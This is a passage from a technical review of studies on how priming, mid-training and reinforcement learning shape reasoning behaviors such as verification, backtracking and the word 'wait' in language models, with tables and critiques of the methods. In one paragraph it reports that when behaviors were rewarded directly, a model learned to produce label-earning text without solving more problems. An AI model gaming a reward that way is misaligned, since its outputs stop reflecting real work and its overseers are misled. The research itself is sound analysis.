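- **Adaptive search:** changing the search strategy in response to earlier results
- **Error recovery:** noticing and correcting an earlier mistake

Every successful run came from Gemini and every failed run from Qwen, so some of these differences could be general differences between the two models rather than causes of success. Comparing Gemini's successful runs with its failed runs would have avoided this problem. The behaviors were also more frequent in stronger models on three web benchmarks, but stronger models differ from weaker ones in many other ways.

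For priming, Jin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash attempt each question ten times and kept the runs that showed all four behaviors. They compared these with randomly chosen runs and with runs that reached the correct answer. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's average score on the web benchmarks. The last two priming sets contained 10,000 steps each, and the others contained 20,000.

| Priming data | Before RL | After RL |
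|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Random runs | 12.5% | 18.4% |
| Runs with correct answers | 12.6% | 20.0% |
| Runs with all four behaviors | 11.8% | 22.3% |
| All four behaviors, only correct answers | 11.3% | 23.6% |
| All four behaviors, only wrong answers | 9.3% | 23.5% |
| Runs chosen for information verification | – | 17.4% |
| All four behaviors, smaller set | – | 19.7% |

The paper's headline figures are relative gains over direct RL of 37.2% on web tasks and 6.2% on questions that require combining several facts. The first matches the result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose score rose from 14.5% to 19.9%. The second matches the result for Qwen, whose score rose from 61.7% to 65.5%. On both kinds of task, the other model gained more.

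These comparisons include the general benefit of imitating Gemini. On web tasks, priming Qwen on randomly chosen Gemini runs raised its score by 4.5 points over direct RL, and selecting runs for the behaviors added another 3.9. Selecting for the behaviors beat selecting for correct answers by only 2.3 points. For Llama, the paper reports an average of 13.3% for priming on correct answers, but the three scores it summarizes average 17.4%, which reduces the lead from selecting for behaviors from 6.6 points to 2.5.

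Priming on runs with correct answers and on runs with wrong answers gave nearly identical results when all the runs contained the behaviors. This extends Gandhi and colleagues' finding to a very different task, though the wrong answers again came from a capable model.

Priming for one behavior, information verification, helped less than priming for all four. But verification was the most common behavior in Gemini's runs, and Jin and colleagues apparently did not exclude runs that also showed the others. The comparison is therefore between a weaker filter and a stronger one, and doesn't isolate the effect of verification. Runs with all four behaviors were also longer, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 3.9 for runs chosen for correct answers, so they may have taught Qwen mainly to keep searching.

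Format is a less likely explanation here than in the word problems. Without priming, Qwen learned to write valid search commands within 20 steps of RL and kept writing them, but its accuracy soon leveled off. The primed model followed the format less consistently and still did better.

Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the behaviors directly, adding 0.1 to the reward for each one that appeared in a run. Error recovery rose from 39.7% of runs to 86.5%, but accuracy on the GAIA benchmark was 7.8%, compared with 16.3% after ordinary RL. The model had apparently learned to produce text that earned the label without solving more problems. Elsewhere, the paper reports a GAIA score of 11.7% for what seems to be the same ordinary RL, so small differences between these runs should be interpreted cautiously.

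Priming can also teach an unhelpful version of a behavior. In *ASTER* (2026), which trains models to use tools over many steps, priming on examples with few tool calls was no better than RL without priming. The paper attributes this to a bias toward shallow verification. By contrast, in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), which covers command-line agents, Qwen3-8B did worst without priming. Narrow and diverse priming examples gave similar scores before RL, but the diverse ones led to much better results after it.

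### Changing Llama's mid-training

*OctoThinker* describes a much larger intervention, made before any fine-tuning. Copies of Llama-3.2-3B received about 20 billion tokens of mid-training, with the data mix varied between copies, and then RL on mathematics problems.

| Change to the mid-training data | Effect after RL |
|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus, a set of mathematical web pages | Marginal gain, with the same repetitive responses as before |
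| MegaMath-Web-Pro, a higher-quality set | Large gain |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% short worked answers | No further gain |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% long reasoning traces | Further gain, but unstable training |
| Short worked answers plus 1% instruction data | Better results after 200 steps |
| More tokens, from 20 to 70 to 100 billion | Further gains each time |

The long traces are the ingredient most likely to contain checking and backtracking, so their effect gives some support to the behavioral explanation. The long traces also caused sudden drops in accuracy and very long responses. The researchers reduced these problems with a more detailed prompt and a length limit that rose in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

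But the paper argues that the quality of the mathematical text matters most. In the final recipe, Llama first trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, which raised its average on four mathematics benchmarks from 10.6% to 21.7% before any RL. It then trained on another 20 billion tokens that included long traces, short answers or both. After RL, the version with long traces performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two were only slightly behind. If backtracking in the long traces were the main cause, the version with short answers should have done much worse.

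Mathematical content therefore probably explains much of the effect, with some additional benefit from long reasoning. The evidence can't fully separate the two because the researchers did not label behaviors in any of the data, and web pages can also contain checks and corrections. The researchers also left it to future work to separate the effect of question-and-answer format from that of content. The intervention used more than 26,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues' 8.3-million-token corpus, so the two interventions could work quite differently.

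Two later studies each support one side. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters did worse on MATH after direct RL than after SFT followed by RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to its pretraining narrowed the gap, which suggests that content matters. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), mid-training on text with written thoughts added led to substantially better results after RL than mid-training on the raw text. The full method also includes RL during mid-training, and with it Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.38, compared with 0.12 for RL alone. The added thoughts may supply useful behaviors, but they may also explain the subject matter more fully.

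### Where the studies agree

Across these tasks, accuracy just after priming poorly predicts accuracy after RL. Misra and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the two in their 361 versions with full-length solutions, most of which contained deliberate errors. In one comparison in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), training on diverse examples without repetition gave scores about 5% lower before RL and about 6% higher after it. A developer who picks the most accurate primed model could therefore discard the one that RL would improve most.

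The studies also agree that priming examples can contain wrong answers, provided that the reasoning still concerns the question. They give much less support to the idea that these particular behaviors are necessary. Ordinary solutions prepared models well for knights-and-knaves puzzles, and eight wrong sums were enough preparation for grade-school problems. Models can also learn backtracking through RL in a simple enough setting. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small pathfinding model trained with RL on its own sampled paths learned to leave dead ends efficiently.

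The best amount of backtracking in the examples seems to depend on whether the task requires search. Some backtracking helped on Countdown and Sudoku, but Arc-1D needed none once the examples demonstrated the rules. The exact number of backtracks probably matters less when it varies between examples, as in Cen and colleagues' data, though nobody has compared fixed and varied numbers on the same task.

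No single experiment rules out all the other explanations. Jin and colleagues have the best evidence against a pure format effect, but their behavior-rich runs were longer. Cai and colleagues' results with one and three backtracks make length alone an unlikely explanation, but they come from single runs. Yao and colleagues averaged three runs and included ordinary solutions, but did not remove any checks those solutions may already have contained. All three studies trained models with at most 7 billion parameters, and two relied on examples written by a stronger model. A behavior that helps a small model imitate a stronger one may add little to a larger model that already reasons well.

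## Comparing behaviors before and after reinforcement learning

In priming studies, researchers change a model's behaviors before RL and then measure its accuracy. Researchers can instead label the same model's traces before and after RL to find out whether RL created a behavior, made an existing one more common, or left it unchanged. The answer depends heavily on how carefully they measure the base model.

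### Measuring the base model first

If a judge finds no backtracking in 500 of a base model's traces, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, because the 95% upper confidence limit for an event that never occurs in n independent trials is roughly 3/n. At that rate, a training set of 8,000 problems with eight attempts at each would contain almost 400 traces with backtracking. RL could then make a behavior that had looked absent much more common, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that RL had created it.

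The same change can also look large or small depending on how the researcher expresses it. A rise from 1% of traces to 5% is fivefold but only four percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% is ten points but a relative increase of only 20%. Reporting the rates before and after training avoids this problem.

The prompt can matter even more, because a base model may write little usable reasoning under an unsuitable template. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. After RL with Qwen's template, the model averaged 51.4%, a gain of about 25 points over the base model with that template but only 13 over the base model with no template. The template can distort behavior counts in the same way, since a model that never attempts the question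 has no result to check.

### Ten base models under one recipe

Zeng and colleagues applied zero-RL to ten base models with the same algorithm and settings. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the difficulty matched to the model's ability. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for format. GPT-4o then labeled the cognitive behaviors in the models' responses to olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. The table shows eight of the models, with each model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

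| Base model | Average score before and after RL | Behaviors on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3 → 18.6 | Rare throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | Enumeration and verification rise three- to fourfold from a low level |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | Enumeration and verification rise three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | Verification and backtracking rise from almost 0% of responses to about 50% |
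| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | Subgoal setting rises four- to fivefold |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | Subgoal setting rises four- to fivefold |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | Common from the start, with little change |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | Common from the start, with little change |

The other two models also improved: Qwen-2.5-14B from 43.2 to 56.8 and Qwen-2.5-Math-7B from 37.2 to 59.5.

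These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a base model needs the behaviors at the start to improve. Mistral-Small-24B began with almost no verification or backtracking and gained 22.0 points, while Qwen-2.5-7B began with plenty of both and gained 14.9. Mistral had more room to improve, but it also eliminated a larger share of its errors, about 30% compared with 25% for Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model that stalled in Countdown, roughly doubled its score from a similarly unpromising start.

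A weaker version of the claim is still possible. Mistral-Small-24B may have checked its work or backtracked in a few attempts outside the judge's sample, and RL could have built on those. But if a behavior can be too rare for a judge to find and still common enough for RL to use, a low measured rate is not a good reason to expect a model to stall.

The initial behaviors could still be an advantage. Qwen-2.5-7B finished ahead of Mistral-Small-24B, which has more than three times as many parameters. But Zeng and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used a lot of synthetic data in pretraining, so the Qwen models probably had other advantages too.

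Longer responses may account for some of the increases. During training, DeepSeek-Math-7B's average response grew from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200. If 10% of responses contained a check at first, the extra length would raise the share to about 34% even with no change in the rate per token, much like the rise that Zeng and colleagues report. Length alone does not explain the increase for Mistral-Small-24B. If 1% of its responses had contained a check at first, they would have had to become almost 70 times longer for the share to reach 50%.

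Responses can also get longer for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that standard GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length, so a token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than a token in a short one. This can make wrong answers longer over time. Zeng and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division, so the bias shouldn't affect their results, but it could affect comparisons in other studies.

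Mistral-7B-v0.1 improved with no measured growth in the behaviors, but GPT-4o labeled them on OlympiadBench, where the model's score rose only from 2.4% to 4.1%. About two-thirds of the model's gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. The labels therefore can't show how it solved these easier problems. Kou and colleagues also failed to reproduce the model's published accuracy, getting 5.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark where Zeng and colleagues report 15.8%.

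Zeng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B before RL, for 100 or 500 steps, on short worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Fine-tuning raised accuracy at the start of RL but lowered it at the end, and the final loss was larger with 500 steps of fine-tuning than with 100. Enumeration, verification and backtracking also peaked at lower levels. This agrees with the priming experiments, in which examples without search could limit a model's improvement. It doesn't show that less frequent use of these behaviors caused the lower accuracy, because the fine-tuning also taught the model to write short answers.

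### Reflection before RL

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero, sometimes showed self-reflection even before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 MATH questions in R1-Zero's template and sampled eight responses to each. They counted a question only if both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini found self-reflection in at least one response, a rule meant to remove each method's false positives. For example, the keyword search matched an instruction to increase a number and "check again", which GPT-4o-mini could reject because it describes a loop in a calculation rather than self-reflection.

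By this measure, DeepSeek-V3-Base and nearly all the other base models tested produced a fair amount of reflection. In one response, DeepSeek-V3-Base interrupts a calculation about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. RL therefore seems to have made an existing behavior more frequent, though it may also have changed when or how well the model reflects.

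*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, looks for the ability even earlier, in 40 pretraining checkpoints of three OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. In one test, the model receives a question and a worked solution with a planted error, such as a wrong sum, followed by "Wait,". Another test replaces the planted solution with the model's own wrong answer to a question that every tested checkpoint of the same size had failed. The researchers ran both tests on six sets of questions about mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, for a total of 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set.

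The models corrected at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations and at least one of their own errors in 154. This standard is very easy to meet, because one correction is enough and one of the sets has more than 9,000 questions. The researchers also treat every correct answer as a sign of reflection, even if the model ignores the faulty solution, never mentions the error, and solves the problem from scratch.

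The trend over pretraining is more convincing. A separate classifier flagged text that explicitly recognizes a mistake, and people confirmed between 95% and 100% of the flagged cases. On all six sets, this explicit reflection became more common as pretraining increased. Even a 7B checkpoint from very early in pretraining, after 38 billion tokens, could continue the prompt with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number."

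But in most of these tests, the researchers wrote the "Wait," themselves. RL can only reinforce checks that the model begins on its own, which may be much rarer. When Kou and colleagues sampled the finished OLMo-2 7B base model, it wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. A model that can correct an error when prompted may therefore still produce few corrections for RL to reinforce.

### Where "wait" comes from

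Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted it in responses to MATH-500 and classed a model as using it if the word appeared at least once per 20,000 tokens. The table shows seven of their comparisons.

| Model and training stage | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero-RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
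| Mistral-Small-24B, zero-RL (Zeng and colleagues' model) | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, zero-RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% → 79.0% | Below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B, zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RL after fine-tuning on traces with "Wait," | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

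The word stayed below the threshold in 17 of 18 zero-RL runs that started from a base model without it. Accuracy across the 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 points. Part of that gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scores 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4% before RL, depending on the template and sampling settings. Even so, the runs show that large gains don't require the word. Kou and colleagues also looked for substitutes such as "hmm" and "hold on" in their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math models and found almost none.

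In most of the lineages they traced, the word came from training data. OLMo-3 7B hardly used it during pretraining but began using it often in mid-training, when its developers added reasoning traces to the data. Of 14 models that started without the word and were then trained on reasoning traces, 13 began using it. The timing suggests that the traces were the source, although mid-training changed other parts of the data too.

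RL does not always make a marker more common, even when the base model already uses it. The released zero-RL recipes for OLMo-3 and MiMo made the word more common. But when Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO on the same OLMo-3 base model, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the word's rate after 400 steps was 0.81 times the original, compared with 1.58 times in the released OLMo-3 run at the same step.

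The measured increase also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, RL multiplied OLMo-3's rate by about 2.5. At 0.6, it multiplied the rate by 15, from 5.1 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, but 29% of the trained model's responses reached the length limit, so repetition may account for much of that increase.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait," and then applied GRPO. After 400 steps, the word did not appear once in about three million tokens. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had been too long to finish and earn a reward, so RL might have removed the word only by favoring short responses. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a higher length limit and counted only finished responses. The word still almost disappeared,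 so training a model to use a marker before RL does not guarantee that the model will keep it.

In the one exception among the 18 runs, Qwen3-4B-Base began to write sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here" after General-Reasoner's training. Other runs on the same base model have given different results. Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run ended with only 0.03 such sentences per 1,000 tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also trained the model with GRPO, and its use of "Wait" on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from about 0.3 to 5.7 per response, or from roughly 0.09 to 0.88 per 1,000 tokens.

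A base model with a rate of 0.09 counts as already using the word under Kou and colleagues' threshold, so this result doesn't strictly contradict theirs. The AIME problems are also harder than most of MATH-500 and may call for more reconsideration. But the three outcomes suggest that whether a base model uses a marker can depend on the problems and the prompt. The finding that RL rarely introduces "wait" is best supported for the Qwen2.5 models, which make up most of the 18 runs.

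### A behavior without its marker

The two sets of results for Mistral-Small-24B look contradictory. GPT-4o labeled verification and backtracking in almost none of the model's responses before training and in about half afterward. Kou and colleagues counted only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the same trained model. The few genuine ones were all "But wait!" after the final answer, and the rest were in garbled text.

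The simplest explanation is that the model learned to check its work using words other than "wait". In the trace that Zeng and colleagues published, the model rejects its first solution and tries another without using that word, so a keyword search for it would have missed the change.

However, the two measurements come from different problems, and GPT-4o may have labeled behaviors that weren't there. It had the same instructions for both versions of the model and found almost nothing in the base model, so false labels alone can't explain the increase. They could explain part of it if GPT-4o is more likely to mislabel clear, organized text. Kou and colleagues' own audit showed how much a judge's errors can differ between a base model and its trained version. Human labels for a few dozen Mistral responses from before and after RL would help determine how much of the increase is real.

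A model can also write "wait" without reconsidering anything. Late in OLMo-3's zero-RL training, the model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already correct. Experts examined 27 uses of "wait" from the model after mid-training and judged only 15 to be reflective. A study of R1-Zero's "aha moment" would therefore need separate baselines for how often the base model wrote the word and how often it reconsidered something.

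### Whether four behaviors are the right level of description

Several papers from 2026 describe what RL adds without using the four behaviors. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, focus on the first tokens of a response. They made OLMo-3 7B begin every response with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", then let it continue. This raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78% without changing its parameters, compared with 75% for the version trained with RL.

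RL also made this opening more likely. In a 300-step run on OLMo-3, the probability of the period and blank line followed by "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65. On the same text, the predictions of the models before and after RL differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that. Longer responses do not alone explain the benefit, since some other openings led to responses roughly twice as long as those after "Okay" but scored below the base model with no fixed opening.

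Opening a response with "Okay" seems to work because of the text that followed the word in training. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of those data and repeated the mid-training. When responses started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data.

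This offers another explanation for why several behaviors often increase together. RL may make the model more likely to write in the style of its reasoning traces, which already includes checking and changing course. OLMo-3 picked up "Wait" at the same stage of training. If so, the behaviors in the base model still matter, but their average rate can be a poor measure of them. A model that checks its work in every response that starts with "Okay", but rarely starts that way, would have about the same average rate as a model that is barely able to check its work.

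Forcing an opening recovered less of the gain when Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. RL raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. An opening may have recovered more in OLMo-3 because mid-training had tied one opening very closely to reasoning traces. The RL runs also used different problems and may have changed the models to different degrees.

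To find the rest of the gain, Zhang, Lu and colleagues combined the two models. Both models read the text so far, and the base model sampled the next token as usual unless they disagreed on the most likely one, in which case the procedure took the trained model's choice. Disagreements made up about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. Using the base model's own top choice at those points instead, after the same opening, gave 14.7%. Most of the additional benefit therefore came from the trained model's choices, not just from less random sampling.

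Replacing 4% of the tokens in a 6,200-token response means about 250 replacements, which is more than the "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues classified the replacements in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had always failed. About three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2.6% were openings, pause words such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re-", as in "Re-check".

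Those figures don't show that checking and backtracking account for little of the gain, because the categories describe words rather than behaviors. Replacing "So" with "But" can turn a conclusion into a check, and after that single replacement the base model may write the whole check itself. The combined procedure nearly doubled the average length of the base model's responses, so some replacements clearly affected much more than one token.

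Forcing the base model to write "Wait" when it began a new heading after a formula cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing the word whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens cut accuracy to 6.3%. Both rules made the word more common without giving the model a reason to check its work at that point. These results are evidence against the word itself causing the gain from reinforcement learning, but they don't test whether well-timed checks help.

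A third account starts with the token limit. An unfinished response earns no reward, so RL can raise a model's score just by teaching it to answer in time. *What Outcome RL Buys* splits each gain into three parts:

change in accuracy = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the part of the gain that comes from completing more responses within the limit, and reliability is the part that comes from getting more of the completed responses right. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its responses before RL and 90% after, and 80% of the finished responses are correct both times. Accuracy rises from 48% to 72%, and the whole gain comes from finishing. Reach covers problems that one model solves and the other gets wrong in all eight attempts.

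The paper applies this to 20 released models on physics and mathematics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the combined size of the changes in finishing and reliability. For 16 of the models, the starting model already finished nearly all its responses within the limit used for training, and reliability on physics rose in all 16. Reach never added more than 2.1 points.

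In a separate run on an 8-billion-parameter model, RL halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" per response. The model's reliability did not change on problems that it finished both before and after training. The main change was that its responses showed less hesitation and it finished more often. A researcher who tracked only backtracking words might have wrongly expected lower accuracy.

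These models had already learned to write long reasoning traces before RL, so they started with plenty of checking and backtracking, but base models can be quite different. On two competition benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues found that the trained Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model with up to 128 attempts per problem. With Qwen3-4B on AIME, the trained model's lead over its base model disappeared by 256 attempts, when both had solved about 61% of the problems. RL thus seems to let Mistral solve more problems in a realistic number of attempts, perhaps because its base model so rarely wrote an organized solution.

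The four behaviors are probably most informative for a model like Mistral-Small-24B, which shows few of them at first and develops them during training. For a model that already reasons at length, the share of finished responses may explain more of the gain than the behaviors do. For a model like OLMo-3, it would be useful to label the base model's traces with and without the "Okay" opening. If the opening alone raised verification and backtracking to the levels seen after RL, RL would mainly have changed how often the model starts to reason this way. If the opening raised accuracy but not the behaviors, the four labels would not capture the cause of the improvement.

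## Interpreting a labeled behavior: correct answers and real checking

If verification becomes twice as common during RL, the added checks may still do nothing for the model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues noticed early on that R1-Zero's answers to MATH questions weren't necessarily more accurate when it reflected. Later studies measure how strongly each behavior correlates with correct answers, and test whether text that reads like a check has any effect.

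### Accuracy with and without a behavior

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* defines Behavioral Lift as the accuracy of traces with a behavior minus the accuracy of traces without it. Among text-only models, for example, 71.3% of traces with self-correction ended in a correct answer, compared with 58.9% of those without it, so the Lift of self-correction is +12.4 percentage points.

The data consist of 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Eight of the models are "thinking" models, trained to write a long trace before answering, and most of the other seven are ordinary instruction-tuned ("instruct") models. The table shows how often each kind of text-only model used the nine behaviors on MATH-500, and the Lift across all text-only traces. The last column repeats the comparison within single questions, using eight traces on each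 of 250 MATH-500 problems from the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B.

| Behavior | Share of traces, thinking / instruct | Lift (points) | Within-question difference, thinking / instruct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | 78.9% / 74.4% | +80.3 | +59.6 / +72.8 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% / 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 / +51.8 |
| Self-awareness | 52.6% / 36.8% | +52.7 | +18.7 / +15.8 |
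| Goal tracking | 80.4% / 81.7% | +52.5 | +40.5 / +43.4 |
| Evidence citation | 86.1% / 91.2% | +49.1 | +29.9 / +26.8 |
| Planning | 91.2% / 92.3% | +26.3 | +12.0 / +13.8 |
| Self-correction | 54.6% / 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 / +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% / 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 / +2.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 43.5% / 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 / −9.4 |

Thinking models correct themselves, test hypotheses and express uncertainty three to five times as often as instruct models, but these three behaviors have the lowest Lift. Most other behaviors are about equally common in both kinds of model. The broad ranking was similar for seven frontier models on a graduate-level science test, though the judge saw only the text those models make visible. On that test, self-correction had a Lift of +14.1 and uncertainty acknowledgment had a Lift of −23.2.

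The extra self-correction in thinking models doesn't have to come from RL. The researchers also labeled traces from two versions of OLMo-3 7B that had been through SFT but not RL. The version fine-tuned to think corrected itself in 34.5% of its traces, and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions did so in only 1.0%.

### How difficulty distorts Lift

A behavior can help on every question and still have a negative Lift if models use it mostly on hard ones. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Without the behavior, it gets 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right. The behavior raises both rates by 10 percentage points, but the model uses it on 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones.

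| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the behavior | 18 of 20 correct (90%) | 24 of 80 correct (30%) | 42 of 100 correct (42%) |
| Without it | 64 of 80 correct (80%) | 4 of 20 correct (20%) | 68 of 100 correct (68%) |
| Difference | +10 points | +10 points | −26 points |

The pooled Lift is −26 points because most of the traces with the behavior are attempts at hard questions. If the model instead used the behavior on 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, the pooled Lift would be +46 points, even though the benefit would still be only 10 points.

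In real traces, some behaviors seem to be more common on harder problems and others on easier ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, report that models distilled from R1 used a more self-reflective tone on harder problems. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, thinking models that take images expressed uncertainty in 85.1% of their traces on visual puzzles, where their accuracy was 36.5%, and in 51.6% of their traces on visual mathematics, where their accuracy was 77.5%. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found that reasoning models re-examined their answers more often on easier mathematics problems. Pooling easy and hard problems would therefore tend to make hesitation look worse than it is and re-examination look better than it is.

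Pooling different models can also distort the result. Among models that take images, uncertainty acknowledgment had a Lift of −30.2 points in thinking models and −24.8 in instruct models, but only −16.1 when the researchers combined them. Thinking models expressed more uncertainty and were also more accurate, so pooling hid part of the negative relationship.

The within-question comparison removes these problems because it compares traces from the same model on the same question. For the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, the difference for uncertainty acknowledgment was close to zero, so the negative Lift in the pooled data may largely reflect hard questions. The difference for self-correction was +26.7 points, well above its Lift of +16.5 across all the text-only thinking models. We would expect this if difficulty had been hiding some of the benefit, but results from one small model on one set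 of problems can't establish it.

The researchers conclude that the ranking holds within questions, which is roughly true for most behaviors. But in the thinking model, self-correction rises from seventh place to fifth, less than four points below confidence calibration. This weakens the paper's claim that no behavior is both strongly amplified by training and strongly predictive of success.

Two attempts at the same question can still differ in ways that matter. In particular, a model can correct itself only after making a mistake. Suppose that three of eight attempts reach the right answer without a mistake, two make a mistake and correct it, and three make the same mistake and leave it uncorrected. Both attempts with self-correction succeed, compared with three of the six without it, a difference of +50 percentage points. Yet the attempts that needed no correction do just as well as those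 that corrected a mistake. A better comparison for measuring the effect of correction includes only the five attempts with a mistake, of which the two corrected ones succeed and the other three fail.

### Recovery after an error

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* attempts this with a second measure, the Recovery Rate. It is the accuracy of traces in which the judge found at least one of seven kinds of failure, such as an invalid inference or a misread question. On MATH-500, thinking models recovered in 40.8% of such traces and instruct models in 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, instruct models recovered more often, at 24.5% compared with 11.1% for thinking models.

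Among traces with a detected failure, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a correct answer. This result comes from 4,778 traces, but the judge found an invalid inference in 7,143, so it can't cover all the models. It suggests that self-correction is most valuable after a failure, which the overall Lift of +12.4 points does not show.

However, the measure itself may produce some of that difference. When a trace contains an error but still ends correctly, it's often because the model fixed the error, so self-correction should be common among recoveries almost by definition. We can't infer from the association how many errors the model would have fixed if it had reconsidered more often.

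The list of failures also includes "lucky guess", a correct answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. On MATH-500, thinking models answered 18.6% of questions incorrectly and had a Recovery Rate of 40.8%, so recoveries can make up at most about 13% of their traces. The judge labeled 7.9% of their traces as lucky guesses, so by its labels, more than half of the recoveries involved wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Leaving lucky guesses out of the list of failures would give a better measure of repair.

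### A judge that knows the answer

GPT-4o had the correct answers when it labeled these traces, which matters more for some labels than for others. A judge can identify a sentence that withdraws an earlier claim without knowing the correct answer, but "confidence calibration" depends on how strong the judge rates the reasoning. If the trace's answer is wrong, the judge may rate the reasoning as weak and the model as overconfident, even though it would have rated the same text as well calibrated had the answer been correct. The label would then partly measure correctness, and its Lift would be high whether or not calibration helps.

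The pattern of labels makes this a serious concern. GPT-4o labeled confidence calibration in 84.7% of the text-only models' correct traces and 0.6% of their incorrect ones. It labeled expressed uncertainty in nearly 1,000 incorrect traces, but calibration in only about 20. We would expect many more, because a trace that expresses uncertainty and then reaches a wrong answer should often count as well calibrated.

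In one of several checks the researchers offer, the judge gave the calibration label to only 3.4% of the lucky guesses, compared with 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning, so it wasn't giving the label to every correct answer. But the same judge assigned both the calibration and lucky-guess labels from the same information, and their definitions overlap. If it rates the reasoning in a correct trace as bad, it will tend to call the trace a lucky guess and the model's confidence unjustified.

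Comparing GPT-4o with other judges and with people would answer the objection only if those judges and people hadn't seen the correct answers, and the paper doesn't report whether they had. The within-question analysis has the same weakness as the main one because the judge again had information about which attempts were wrong.

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the model's activations. Among correct traces from the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, a probe for confidence calibration scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The label therefore reflects something besides correctness. However, the researchers could not run the same test on incorrect traces, where the judge's knowledge matters most, because too few of them had the label.

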